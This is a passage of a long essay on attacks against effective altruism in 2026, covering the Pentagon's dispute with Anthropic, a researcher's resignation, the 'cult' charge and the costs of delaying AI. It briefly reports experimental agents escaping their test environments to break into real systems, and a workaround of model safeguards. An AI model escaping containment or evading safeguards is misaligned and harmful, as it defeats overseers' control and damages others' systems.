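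Anthropic refused, and in a post on 27 February Hegseth accused the company and Dario Amodei of "duplicity", "cloaked in the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". He called their philosophy "defective altruism" and wrote that their real aim was to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He ordered the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security and said that no military contractor could do any business with it. *Department of War*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, preserves the post in full.

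Behind the insults is a serious argument that elected officials, unlike a supplier's executives, answer to voters for how the military uses its tools. But that argument would apply to a supplier with no philosophy, and people who have never heard of effective altruism also object to mass surveillance. Hegseth's metaphor further weakens the link between effective altruism and Anthropic's position, because if the philosophy was a cloak, it was not the motive. Anthropic's leaders had also been publicly refusing to identify with effective altruism.

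Anthropic said that no punishment would change its position on either use and that it would go to court. It also denied that Hegseth had the legal authority to stop contractors from dealing with the company outside their military work.

Effective altruists on the forum disagreed about what the attack meant for them. One had "never been more proud" to belong to the movement. Another warned that the movement had a public relations problem with half of the American political spectrum and was making it worse. A third pointed out that Anthropic had said only that the technology for autonomous weapons was not yet reliable enough, and did not object to them on principle. That technical objection does not fit well with Hegseth's picture of an ideological company.

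In June the Trump administration placed export controls on two of Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after somebody found a way around their safeguards, and Anthropic shut off access to them. Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt complained that venture capitalists who had accused President Biden of wanting to shut down powerful AI models were now cheering President Trump for doing it. If he is right, their objection to slowing AI depended on who was slowing it and whose models were affected.

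The courts split over the supply-chain designation. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, permanently blocked it. She found that the government's actions were "unlawful retaliation in violation of the First Amendment", as quoted in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026). According to Cathy Gellis at Techdirt, the ruling also covered the order for all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Lin found the government's action arbitrary and capricious.

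Hegseth also drew criticism from the right. *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (Calvert, 2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objected to flimsy allegations of security threats and to officials who lambast companies on social media.

Anthropic then lost its other case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that both rulings could stand because the department had relied on two separate legal designations and each court considered a different one. The majority in Washington held that the department had enough grounds to see a security risk in building Claude further into its systems. As these accounts describe them, neither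 ruling was based on what Anthropic's leaders thought about charity or the long-run future.

### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic because AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Coxon's posts had 173 million views by 25 September, when Johnston (2026) published *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*

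Within days, the heads of the largest AI companies were calling for a slower pace. Amodei wrote an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Altman and Musk supported the idea. That made the warnings harder to attribute to effective altruists, since Altman had publicly disparaged the movement and Musk was Sacks's ally.

On 16 September Sacks suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, according to Hallas (2026) in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. Sacks, an investor, had by then left the post of AI czar, but Scribner described him as a Trump adviser.

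Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who founded SingularityNET, had made a similar claim in more detail a day earlier. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) disputes the popular story that a programmer suddenly became alarmed in the course of his work. Goertzel claims that Coxon had belonged to an organised group of doomers before he worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, that he chose his moment to go public, and that his effective altruist network helped him with a "well-honed media manipulation playbook".

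If Goertzel has the history right, journalists should have reported it, because a warning from a longtime believer is less surprising than one from a convert. But "orchestrated" can mean two things. People who resign in protest often plan the announcement and ask friends to spread it, which has no bearing on whether the warning is true. It would be far more damaging if somebody had directed Coxon to resign or to say things he did not believe, but Goertzel does not claim this. He grants that Coxon's fear seems "heartfelt" and mentions that Coxon left two months before his shares in the company vested. That financial loss makes a stunt less likely.

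Hubinger's reply is also hard to reconcile with Sacks's theory that the alarm was a ploy to benefit the big AI companies, because Hubinger is a senior Anthropic researcher and he told the public that his employer had no plan.

### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

The administration responded in the week after Coxon's resignation. On 14 September Trump told Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the robots will not be taking over" and that "the whole thing is a hoax". In the same week a Department of War account on X posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", followed by a promise that the United States would stay "AI DOMINANT". The White House reposted it.

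The slogan appeared on the account of the department's chief technology officer. That job belongs to Emil Michael, a former Uber executive who is now under secretary for research and engineering. Michael told Fox News that effective altruism and the push for AI safety come from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Nolan and Forlini add that he called the ideology "dangerous". Speaking for the government in 2026, he treated the movement and AI safety as one thing, as many of the investors had in 2023.

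The posts were part of a wider campaign. Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. Nolan and Forlini see the campaign as a way to discredit public anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. They also show that the movement makes a convenient opponent, since 70 per cent of effective altruists in a 2024 survey on its forum leaned left and some have argued for open borders.

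A political adviser to Trump who did not work in the White House went further in a memo that began circulating there in the week of 21 September. Curi and Caputo, who obtained the memo, describe it as an attempt to portray effective altruism as a fringe and cultish group. The adviser wrote that the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The shrimp line refers to effective altruists who worry about farmed animals, including ones whose capacity to suffer is uncertain.

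The memo listed Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the movement's network, and said that Daniela's husband once led a philanthropy that funds AI safety. Under the heading "The Anthropic knot", it presented these connections as evidence of a common project. The family connection is real, but Dario Amodei was not one of the movement's founders.

The line about foreigners distorts the movement's case for giving abroad. An American who believes charity should begin at home can reject that case without having any view about AI. The memo used an argument about foreign aid to discredit a warning about AI.

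In October, Peter Singer, a philosopher whose arguments about poverty and animals helped inspire the movement, answered the slogan and the memo in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Singer, 2026). He pointed to GiveWell, a charity evaluator that has directed $1.4 billion to charities it expects to save more than 340,000 lives. That is more than the $1 billion Weiss-Blatt attributes to the main donors on AI risk, and it is a good reply to anyone who thinks effective altruists care only about shrimp and AI. But it does not answer Sacks, because a movement can save hundreds of thousands of lives and still have too much influence over AI policy.

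Few of the hostile remarks from that month came from investors speaking only for themselves. Curi and Caputo quoted one exception, an unnamed Democratic donor and technology entrepreneur with money in an AI company. "What they believe is crazy. And it's dangerous," this person said of effective altruists, and called what they say about AI safety "bullshit". The quotation shows that the hostility was not confined to Trump's supporters, but the speaker had a financial stake in AI, gave no reasons and did not have to defend the remark in public.

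### Two maps of influence

By the autumn, each side was accusing the other of running a paid campaign. As evidence against the critics, Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts from dozens of accounts on X and sorted them into nine lines of attack. One called effective altruism a "doomer cult", and another tied AI safety to the "woke left". Versions of these arguments had long circulated, but all nine spiked immediately after Coxon resigned.

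Johnston found that many of the most active accounts had links to the White House, the AI industry or industry-funded political groups. He names Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of their advocacy, and the All-In podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. He concludes that the accusation of a coordinated campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

Johnston chose the accounts because they were promoting the attacks, and he found the posts by searching for keywords. His figures can therefore show when the attacks rose, but not what share of all opinion about AI they made up. A sudden rise could also come from many people reacting separately to the same news. Some of the people who posted often had no known ties to the industry, and a few were on the left. Johnston concedes that many well-funded groups are trying hard to spread warnings about AI.

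*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), published in a student newspaper, the *Stanford Review*, made the fullest version of the opposite case. It starts with an incident in which more than 1,200 experimental OpenAI agents escaped their test environments and broke into real systems. OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, disclosed the incident on 21 July. Two days later Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced a bill in Congress that would require a "kill switch" for AI, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced an amended AI bill of his own. Anthropic was among the largest contributors to both men's campaigns.

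On 28 July about 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI research. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise it. Wang traces both to effective altruism through past jobs, donations and funders, and concludes that the campaign for a slowdown was premeditated.

Several of these links are strong. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an account on the movement's forum since 2015 and spoke at one of its conferences in 2016. Others are weak. Wang notes that Longview Philanthropy, where Hedley was a director from 2024 to 2025, received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, but FTX had collapsed more than a year before Hedley arrived. Another Guidelight leader, Steven Adler, used to work at the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress,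 and that makes it less likely that he wants to stop it.

The timing may also have a simpler explanation. Legislators and engineers don't need a hidden organiser to respond within a week when more than a thousand AI agents break into real computer systems. Wang does show that people with ties to effective altruism were ready to help, and that Anthropic gives money to politicians who write AI laws, but companies and advocacy groups of every kind do both. Whether the public should worry depends on how much they spend, how openly they spend it, and how much the other side spends, none of which can be learned from lists of acquaintances.

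### Did the charges change?

The next table covers the later statements. It uses the same labels for the four charges from 2023 and 2024 and adds two new charges. "Money and influence" is the charge that effective altruists use donations or organised campaigns to steer public opinion or policy. "Un-American" is the charge that they put something else ahead of the country.

| Speaker | Religion or cult | Against progress | Unfit to govern | AI risk is mistaken | Money and influence | Un-American | EA named |
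|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Investors and founders** | | | | | | | |
| David Sacks (also an official in 2025) | – | Arguably | – | Arguably | Yes | – | Yes |
| Ben Goertzel | – | – | – | Arguably | Yes | – | Yes |
| Unnamed entrepreneur | – | – | – | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| **Officials** | | | | | | | |
| Pete Hegseth | – | – | Arguably | – | Arguably | Yes | Yes |
| Emil Michael | – | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
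| Department of War slogan | – | Arguably | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Donald Trump | – | – | – | Yes | – | – | No |
| **Outside adviser** | | | | | | | |
| Author of the White House memo | Arguably | – | – | – | Arguably | Yes | Yes |

Among investors and founders, criticism about company boards gave way to criticism about money and influence. In 2023 and 2024, nine of the twelve speakers at least arguably called effective altruists or OpenAI's directors unfit to govern. None of the three later speakers did, but two of them accused the movement of buying or manipulating public opinion. Only Garry Tan had come close to making that accusation earlier, in his remark about the California bill's supporters.

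Three people, one of them anonymous, are too few to establish a trend in an industry. Their statements also end in October 2026, before Anthropic's public offering. Sacks provides the best evidence of a change because he spoke in both periods. In 2023 he wanted different directors and didn't mention effective altruism, but in 2025 and 2026 he talked about the movement's donors instead of the directors. We can't make the same comparison for Vinod Khosla or Aidan Gomez, whose views may not have changed since 2023.

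Dean Ball made the charge about money before Sacks did. In 2024 he traced in detail Open Philanthropy's grants to the group behind California's AI bill. The charge became useful to investors once the fight moved from a boardroom to legislatures, because laws could now harm their interests as well as directors' decisions. Anthropic's success may have helped end the older charge, that people with ties to effective altruism ruin companies. That is hard to argue when the best-known company with such ties is heading for what may be a record stock market listing.

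The accusation of being un-American came only from officials and the memo's author. Investors had warned since 2023 that caution would hand the lead in AI to China, but they were predicting the effects of a policy. Hegseth was judging Anthropic's loyalty when he called its stance "fundamentally incompatible with American principles", and evidence about the dangers of AI could not rebut that.

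## The charge that effective altruism is a religion or a cult

Vinod Khosla called effective altruism a religion in 2023, Mike Solana called it a doomsday cult, and in 2026 a Trump adviser's memo portrayed it as cultish. By then the charge was familiar enough for light entertainment such as Reason's podcast episode *Is effective altruism really a doom cult?* (2026), which also covers the actress Sydney Sweeney.

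People who call effective altruism a religion or a cult may mean that effective altruists hold beliefs no evidence could change. They may mean that the community is closed and its members depend on one another for housing, money and jobs. Or they may mean that its leaders demand obedience. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true of a group without the others.

Khosla used the word "religion" to make a claim only about effective altruists' beliefs. He contrasted religion with "making rational decisions", and in this complaint he did not discuss how effective altruists live or whom they obey. Many religious people would reject his definition. "Cult" normally also implies a closed community and obedience. Solana used that word, but his theory relied mostly on the closed community, because he thought the directors wanted status within a small, insular group.

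### Whether evidence can change their minds

Effective altruism looks most like a religion where it overlaps with the rationalists, an online community devoted to clearer reasoning. Many rationalists expect machines to surpass human intelligence. Johnson (2026) describes an end-times movement that awaits a "Machine God" in *Effective Altruism, AI, and Heresy*. The political scientist Henry Farrell (2023) traces the idea to science fiction in *What OpenAI shares with Scientology*, written during the board crisis. The novelist Vernor Vinge proposed that true AI would transform the world beyond prediction, and he called this event the singularity. Ray Kurzweil built a theory of human progress on it, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and his readers then worked out in great detail what a superhuman machine might do to people.

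A prediction that resembles a prophecy can still rest on evidence, so the resemblance does not show how firmly anyone holds it. Johnson also concedes that rationalists disagree about AI, with some wanting to speed it up and others, including Yudkowsky, expecting it to end the world. They may all believe that powerful AI is coming, but they have no common creed about what to do. Farrell thinks most people who work on existential risk from AI are probably not true believers.

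Venkatesh Rao, a blogger who has had friends among the rationalists for nearly twenty years, makes a more careful version of the claim in *EA Safety* (2026). He accepts that rationalists constantly express doubt by giving probabilities and revising them, but argues that they seldom doubt the model behind those numbers. In his account, they will lower their confidence from 80 per cent to 60, but are much slower to ask whether they have the right idea of what is valuable, or whether another discipline or moral tradition offers an insight that their method cannot represent.

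The best evidence on this comes from *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025), which combines interviews about tropical diseases, lab-grown meat and AI safety. For the AI part, Taillandier interviewed 46 people in effective altruism, existential risk research and transhumanism (a movement that wants to use technology to transform the human condition) between 2016 and 2021, in the San Francisco Bay Area and three English cities. Fifteen more interviews on AI safety followed.

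Effective altruists have changed their minds several times. In 2012 Giving What We Can lowered its estimate of how much good deworming pills do, after reviewers found serious errors in the underlying figures. In 2022 GiveWell removed a deworming charity from its top recommendations. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later worked at Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2016 that he had misjudged the importance of AI risk.

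Rao could accept all of this, because each revision changed a number or a ranking and left the practice of ranking alone. Other findings are harder to reconcile with his view, because they show doubt about the model itself. One interviewee gave to malaria charities while doubting that expected value works at all for the far future, where the figures "are kind of like magic numbers". Another, a fellow at a leading institute for existential risk research, hoped that the turn to AI was not "the fad of a weird longtermist cult". Open Philanthropy divides its money among causes partly because it does not trust any single moral outlook enough to base all its giving on it.

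The movement pays for criticism too. In 2022 its main forum ran a contest with $100,000 in prizes for the best critiques of effective altruism. In 2023 Open Philanthropy held a contest for essays that might change its views on AI risk, and gave one of the top prizes to an argument that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within thirty years. *The Happiness Maximizer*, published on the movement's main forum, argues that effective altruism is itself an existential risk, and that its members are often untroubled when their pursuit of utility leads to conclusions other people find extreme.

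Prizes for criticism are imperfect evidence of an open mind, since the organisers choose the judges and can praise an essay without acting on it. The organisers may also favour objections that fit the movement's own style of argument, as Rao complains. But a group that no evidence could persuade would have little reason to pay strangers for evidence against its beliefs, so Khosla's version of the charge is false as a general description. Rao's narrower version, about moral assumptions, is more plausible, though few people of any outlook revise those often.

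### How closed the community is

The evidence that the movement is insular is stronger. Taillandier and colleagues describe effective altruists sharing houses, meeting at annual conferences and talking on their own forums. The organisers of EA Global, the main conferences, choose attendees from applications. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes AI safety researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks.

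A community this closed can harm the people in it. *Effective Altruism Promises to Do Good Better* (Alter, 2023), published in *Time*, reported that seven women connected to the movement had experienced harassment, coercion or sexual assault within the community. Seven accounts are not enough to show whether abuse is more common there than elsewhere, but a woman risks more by complaining when her housemates, employer and friends all belong to the movement. *Shouldn't charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?*, in *The New Atlantis*, cites the *Time* report alongside the group houses, the polyamory and the leaders' use of a manor house near Oxford, and concludes that it is hard not to think "cult".

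*Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), is the most detailed academic account of how the community sustains itself. Ahmed began the work in 2022 at Princeton, whose technology policy centre, Princeton CITP, lists four collaborators. She told Hendrix (2024), for *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that Sam Bankman-Fried's funding prompted the study. She had known of this "tightly clustered" community as a graduate student at Berkeley and wanted to see how a sudden infusion of money would change it.

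The researchers started with the projects that Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund supported, as Ahmed explained in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*. They then examined web forums and career advice, AI forecasts, safety research, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls this an ethnography, a study of a group's culture by close observation. The group was the AI safety community, which overlaps with effective altruism but is not identical to it.

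Ahmed and colleagues concluded that several groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", meaning people who share values and methods of producing knowledge. The four activities reinforce one another. A computer science student might join a campus group, read the recommended books, take career advice from a website run by effective altruists, get a job at an AI company and spend the evenings reading safety research on the forums. At every stage, the student would meet people who have read the same things. *Epistemic Norms* summarizes the danger as an intellectual monoculture, in which many people make the same mistake because they learned from the same sources.

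This is a serious criticism, but it does not amount to calling the community a cult. The study found members throughout companies, universities and policy organisations, whereas cults usually pull their members away from such places. Ahmed described most of the people she has interviewed as "very earnest", and said that not all of them were effective altruists or longtermists. Some newcomers mainly wanted funding. She told Hendrix about computer science professors who took money from Bankman-Fried's fund to get a semester off from teaching and saw it as just another grant.

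The study deliberately does not examine other communities in depth, so it can't show whether AI safety is more closed than, say, climate science or the world of startup founders. It appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power, whose contributors reviewed one another's papers. Jacob Metcalf, one of the editors, told Hendrix that earlier reviewers elsewhere had found some of the papers too negative or too general about the people in them, and that the editors wanted "a supportive peer review process". Outsiders can easily check the description of the forums and prizes, but less sympathetic reviewers might have asked for a comparison group.

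Mollie Gleiberman, another researcher, makes an accusation closer to what people mean by a cult. According to Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, she distinguishes a "public" effective altruism, concerned with the world's poor, from a "core" that cares about existential risk and discusses it mostly among insiders. In this account, influential members explicitly advised promoting the public cause and keeping quiet about the core one as the best way to grow.

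A recruit who came for bednets and learned of the real priorities later would have reason to feel deceived, but the supposedly hidden doctrine was on sale in bookshops by the 2020s. Toby Ord published *The Precipice*, on existential risk, in 2020, and William MacAskill promoted his longtermist book *What We Owe the Future* on *The Daily Show* in 2022. Bednets are also a real priority, since global health has received more of the movement's money than AI.

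The movement's surveys show that its members have similar backgrounds, which could easily lead them to share blind spots. In the 2024 survey that Nolan and Forlini cite, 68.8 per cent of respondents were men, 75 per cent were white and the average age was 32.4. An earlier survey, which Taillandier and colleagues draw on, found that most were not religious, more than 90 per cent had a degree and a fifth had attended one of the world's top twenty universities.

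Effective altruists' opinions vary more than their backgrounds do. About 30 per cent of survey respondents in 2024 did not describe themselves as left-leaning, and Taillandier and colleagues found open disagreement over whether people alive today, animals or future generations should come first. Insiders also disagree about how closed their community is. Some of the 17 AI safety experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) named insularity and a lack of independent thought among the field's mistakes.

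Outsiders can also observe much of what the movement does. *Getting Good* (Levov, 2026), a magazine essay, opens with the first attendees arriving for an EA Global conference at a Sheraton near Times Square. At the University of Pennsylvania, a student reporter went to the first general meeting of a revived effective altruism club and found cheap pizza, standard-issue sofas and students discussing their careers. The resulting article, *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (34th Street Magazine, 2026), says that in many respects it was "just like any other" club meeting. The movement is therefore only slightly closed for a student who drops in on a club meeting, but considerably closed for someone who lives in a Berkeley group house on a grant from a donor in the movement.

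### Torres and the question of obedience

Émile Torres, a left-wing philosopher and historian of ideas, has been the most persistent advocate of the cult charge. Torres spent ten years in and around effective altruism and worked on AI safety before turning against the movement. *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) calls the movement "a dangerous cult" and compares its leaders to televangelists, who enjoy a different way of life from the one they preach.

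The comparison relies on examples involving money. Torres accuses MacAskill and others of repeating a myth that Bankman-Fried lived modestly, when he had a $35 million penthouse and flew on private jets. MacAskill told television viewers that he gave away half his income but, according to Torres, didn't mention that wealthy friends had given him a $10 million budget to promote his book. The charity behind the Centre for Effective Altruism bought the manor house near Oxford for about $18.5 million, and Torres says most of the community learned of the purchase from Torres's own tweet. Another organisation in the movement used Bankman-Fried's money to acquire a chateau in the Czech Republic.

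If these details are right, some leaders were hypocritical and told ordinary members too little about how they spent money. That is a good reason to demand better accounts, but it doesn't show that members were obedient. Unlike a televangelist's jet, the chateau was paid for by a billionaire rather than by followers. When members heard about the manor house, they publicly demanded an explanation on the movement's forum.

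Torres's political argument is broader. Current Affairs' *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies* (2023) is an interview with Torres. The podcast version, *Where "Effective Altruism" and "Longtermism" Go Wrong (w/ Émile Torres)*, discusses why rich people like a philosophy that emphasises voluntary charity over redistributing political power. It also discusses the danger that people will use a promise of "astronomical future value" to excuse dubious conduct now.

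Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru also group effective altruism with longtermism, transhumanism and several related ideologies under the acronym TESCREAL. Torres told Hendrix that the profit motive explains at most half of what the leading AI companies do. Torres attributes the rest to a shared faith that superintelligence will bring either utopia or extinction.

Torres's theory also applies to Khosla and Solana's own side, so they could not use it without embarrassment. Torres counts Sam Altman among the transhumanists and says that OpenAI, like Anthropic, came directly out of the movement. On this account, the board crisis was a dispute between believers in the same religion, and firing the effective altruists left other believers in charge.

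Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* replies that Torres rarely distinguishes what people believe from the premises of discussions they take part in, and so treats anyone who accepts one of the ideas as accepting them all. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become a machine. This is a fair objection to treating TESCREAL as a single creed, although Torres may still be right about where the companies' founders got their ambitions.

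There is little evidence that members obey leaders. Taillandier and colleagues found tension between what one interviewee called "the elite of the movement" and ordinary activists, partly because the leaders had shifted their focus to existential risk faster than the members. Peter Singer publicly expressed reservations about putting existential risk ahead of poverty. Bill Benzon, who had followed the rationalist site LessWrong for about a decade, commented under Farrell's article that Yudkowsky had no administrative or coercive power there. Other users had questioned Yudkowsky's technical knowledge bluntly but courteously.

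Benzon contrasted this with Scientology, which has a hierarchy and charges its followers fees, but added that the rationalists do have billionaire donors. Those donors are the closest thing the movement has to an authority that people fear to cross. A researcher whose salary depends on one foundation may hesitate to criticise it, even if nobody has told them not to. Academics who depend on grants face similar pressure, but it is worse in AI safety to the extent that one funder dominates the field.

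### The sociologists' criteria

Sociologists disagree on the definition of "cult", and many consider the word an insult and write "new religious movement" instead. Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge kept the word and applied it to religious groups whose novel beliefs put them in tension with the surrounding society. They also thought a religion had to involve the supernatural. Effective altruism does not, since most members are not religious and the superintelligence they fear would be a machine. Their fear of AI also does not set them far apart from other Americans. A *Politico* poll cited by Nolan and Forlini found that 63 per cent thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

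Janja Lalich, a sociologist who once belonged to a Marxist political cult in San Francisco, offers a fairer test for a secular group. In *Bounded Choice* (2004), she compared her former group with Heaven's Gate, whose members killed themselves in 1997. She identified four shared features that don't require belief in a god: charismatic authority, a transcendent belief system, systems of control and systems of influence.

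Effective altruism doesn't meet the criterion of charismatic authority, which is an emotional bond with a leader that makes followers accept whatever the leader does. Effective altruists have admired MacAskill, Yudkowsky and, disastrously, Bankman-Fried, but the movement has no single leader, and its prominent thinkers disagree with one another. In 2018, early employees of Bankman-Fried's trading firm who were close to the movement tried to remove him rather than accept whatever he did.

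Part of the movement meets the criterion of a transcendent belief system, one that explains the past, present and future and offers a path to salvation. Longtermism comes close for people who think that this century will decide whether humanity flourishes for millions of years or dies out, and that their own work on AI may affect the outcome. In the Overthink interview, Ahmed described a "self aggrandizing hero narrative" of this sort, in which people tell themselves they will be the reason for utopia. A donor who gives a tenth of their income to malaria charities need not believe anything like this.

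Effective altruism has few systems of control, meaning explicit rules with penalties for breaking them. The pledge to give a tenth of one's income is voluntary, and nobody enforces it. Rao notes that the movement has no membership card, and Ahmed has met people wearing its branded clothing who said they liked the community but did not really identify as effective altruists.

Leaving is correspondingly easy for most people. Torres left and now asks readers for subscriptions to support articles against the movement. *The sad decline of effective altruism*, whose author discovered Giving What We Can in the late 2000s, says the movement has become "entangled with cults". That differs from calling the movement a cult, since small cults can form at the edge of a large movement without turning all of it into one. People who rely on the movement for rent and friendship would find it much harder to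 leave because of that dependence, though no rule prevents them.

Systems of influence are the informal pressures through which members learn what to think and how to behave. Effective altruism fits this description well, at least for people who live and work inside the movement. They have group houses, forums, shared jargon and constant encouragement to recruit. *Now What?*, a post on LessWrong, jokes about the "classic EA pyramid scheme argument", that a person who brings two others into AI safety multiplies their own impact. It points out that if everyone did this, nobody would be left to do the research. However, medical schools and armies also shape their members this way, and Lalich looked for all four features together.

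By her standard effective altruism is not a cult, although its most committed members live in conditions that could help one to form.

Matthew Adelstein, the student newsletter writer, answered the charge with a joke. He told Roytburg that he would like to see a cult whose members practised effective altruism and saved 50,000 lives a year. "That would be some cult," he said. The argument is weak because a group can do good works and still be closed and demand obedience, as many strict religious orders that ran hospitals did.

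### Whether a cult could be right about AI

Even if effective altruism were a religion or a cult, its members could still be right about AI. The Seventh-day Adventist Church grew out of a movement that wrongly expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844, but Adventists went on to condemn tobacco as a poison about a century before epidemiologists tied smoking to lung cancer. Studying how Adventists organised their congregations would not have shown whether cigarettes were dangerous.

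A reader of Farrell's article made much the same point in the comments. He found it plausible that something smarter than people might not want what people want, and asked Farrell to explain why his own attitude to that risk was right, leaving aside the people who worry about it. Adelstein argued similarly about wealth, telling Roytburg that if rich people agree a risk is serious, that "isn't an argument against it".

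The charge does bear on how much weight to give the movement's testimony. When Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in AI safety, over 60 per cent named a specific recruitment or training project as one of the most important influences on their path, according to *Building the Field of AI Safety*. The number of researchers who worry about AI therefore partly reflects how much donors spent on finding and training them, and their views can't all be counted as independent evidence. Ahmed raised a related worry about the press when she told UCLA DataX, for *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, that about a fifth of the people on *Time*'s recent lists of the most influential people in AI came from AI safety, and that readers may mistake their views for the consensus.

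Discounting effective altruists' testimony does not affect the arguments about AI risk. Someone who ignored every effective altruist would still have to judge whether AI systems are becoming more capable than people and whether anyone can control them.

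## The charge that effective altruism is against progress

Investors who accuse effective altruists of opposing progress argue that delaying AI harms the people it could have treated or taught. Marc Andreessen said that deaths AI could have prevented are a form of murder, and Vinod Khosla wrote during the board crisis that free doctors and nearly free tutors were at stake.

Khosla later applied the argument to the whole world. In *AI Dystopia or Utopia*, slides for Khosla Ventures' 2025 summit, he estimated that 800 million people enjoy a rich life in housing, health care and education, while eight billion want one and can now have it. He called doom talk "a first-world luxury of ivy-league academics". He also wanted society to "overfund" safety research, as long as nobody stopped progress.

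The second half of the argument is that the feared catastrophe is too unlikely to justify the wait. Khosla compared it to an asteroid wiping out humanity. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet in the next century at about one in a million. But IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Investor Vinod Khosla Says China Is More Likely To Kill Us* also quotes Khosla complaining about people who dwell on "this one percent probability of something bad happening". One per cent is ten thousand times one in a million. Khosla did not contradict himself if he meant something much less bad than extinction, as he may have. He would still need to choose a figure, because a year's delay could be justified at one per cent but not at one in a million.

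### What a year's delay costs

About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent. If AI prevented all of these deaths from the day it arrived, delaying it by a year would lead to 60 million more deaths.

The delay might also give researchers time to make AI safer. With 8 billion people alive, each percentage point they took off the chance of human extinction would save 80 million lives in expectation. If AI would prevent all 60 million deaths a year, a year's delay would have to cut the chance of extinction by 0.75 percentage points to save as many lives as it lost. If AI would prevent only a tenth of those deaths, or 6 million, a cut of 0.075 points would be enough.

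The lower figure may be more accurate in the early years. Many people die of illnesses that doctors already know how to prevent or treat. A free AI doctor could diagnose a child's malaria, but somebody would still have to supply the drugs.

This arithmetic counts every death equally, although most people who die in a given year are old and extinction would kill children too. If the average person saved from death would live ten more years, and the average person alive has forty left, each death from delay should count a quarter as much as a death from extinction. The break-even point then falls from 0.75 points to about 0.19. But if AI cured ageing, an old person would gain as many extra years as a child, and the break-even point would return to about 0.75.

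It also counts only people who are alive now. A longtermist would add the quadrillion or more people who might be born if humanity survives. On that count, a year's delay that led to 60 million deaths would be worth it if it cut the risk of extinction by six in a hundred million. Longtermists can therefore accept a long delay for a tiny gain in safety, which people who give much less weight to the unborn may find hard to accept. But someone who cared only about the living would also favour delay if they thought a year's work could cut the risk by a full percentage point.

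Another drawback of waiting is that something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. Denkenberger (2025) posted *Polls on De/Accelerating AI* on the Effective Altruism Forum and, in the comments, supposed that other dangers carry a 0.1 per cent existential risk each year and that building superintelligence now carries a 10 per cent risk. If superintelligence would remove the other dangers, waiting ten years makes sense only if it brings the risk from AI below 9 per cent. Michael Dickens, another commenter, doubted the premise because he thought AI might increase other risks, for example by making biological weapons easier to build.

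### Bostrom's case for haste

Khosla has unexpected support from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* persuaded many effective altruists to worry about AI. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes the most detailed case that waiting too long would be a mistake. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. He rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day while humanity decides whether to proceed.

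Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. With it, medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy when

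(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on curing ageing. If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the highest acceptable risk would drop to a third.

The 97 per cent figure is also less relevant to the dispute than it looks, because few people want to rule out superintelligence forever. Bostrom notes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want an indefinite global ban, seem to favour building it eventually.

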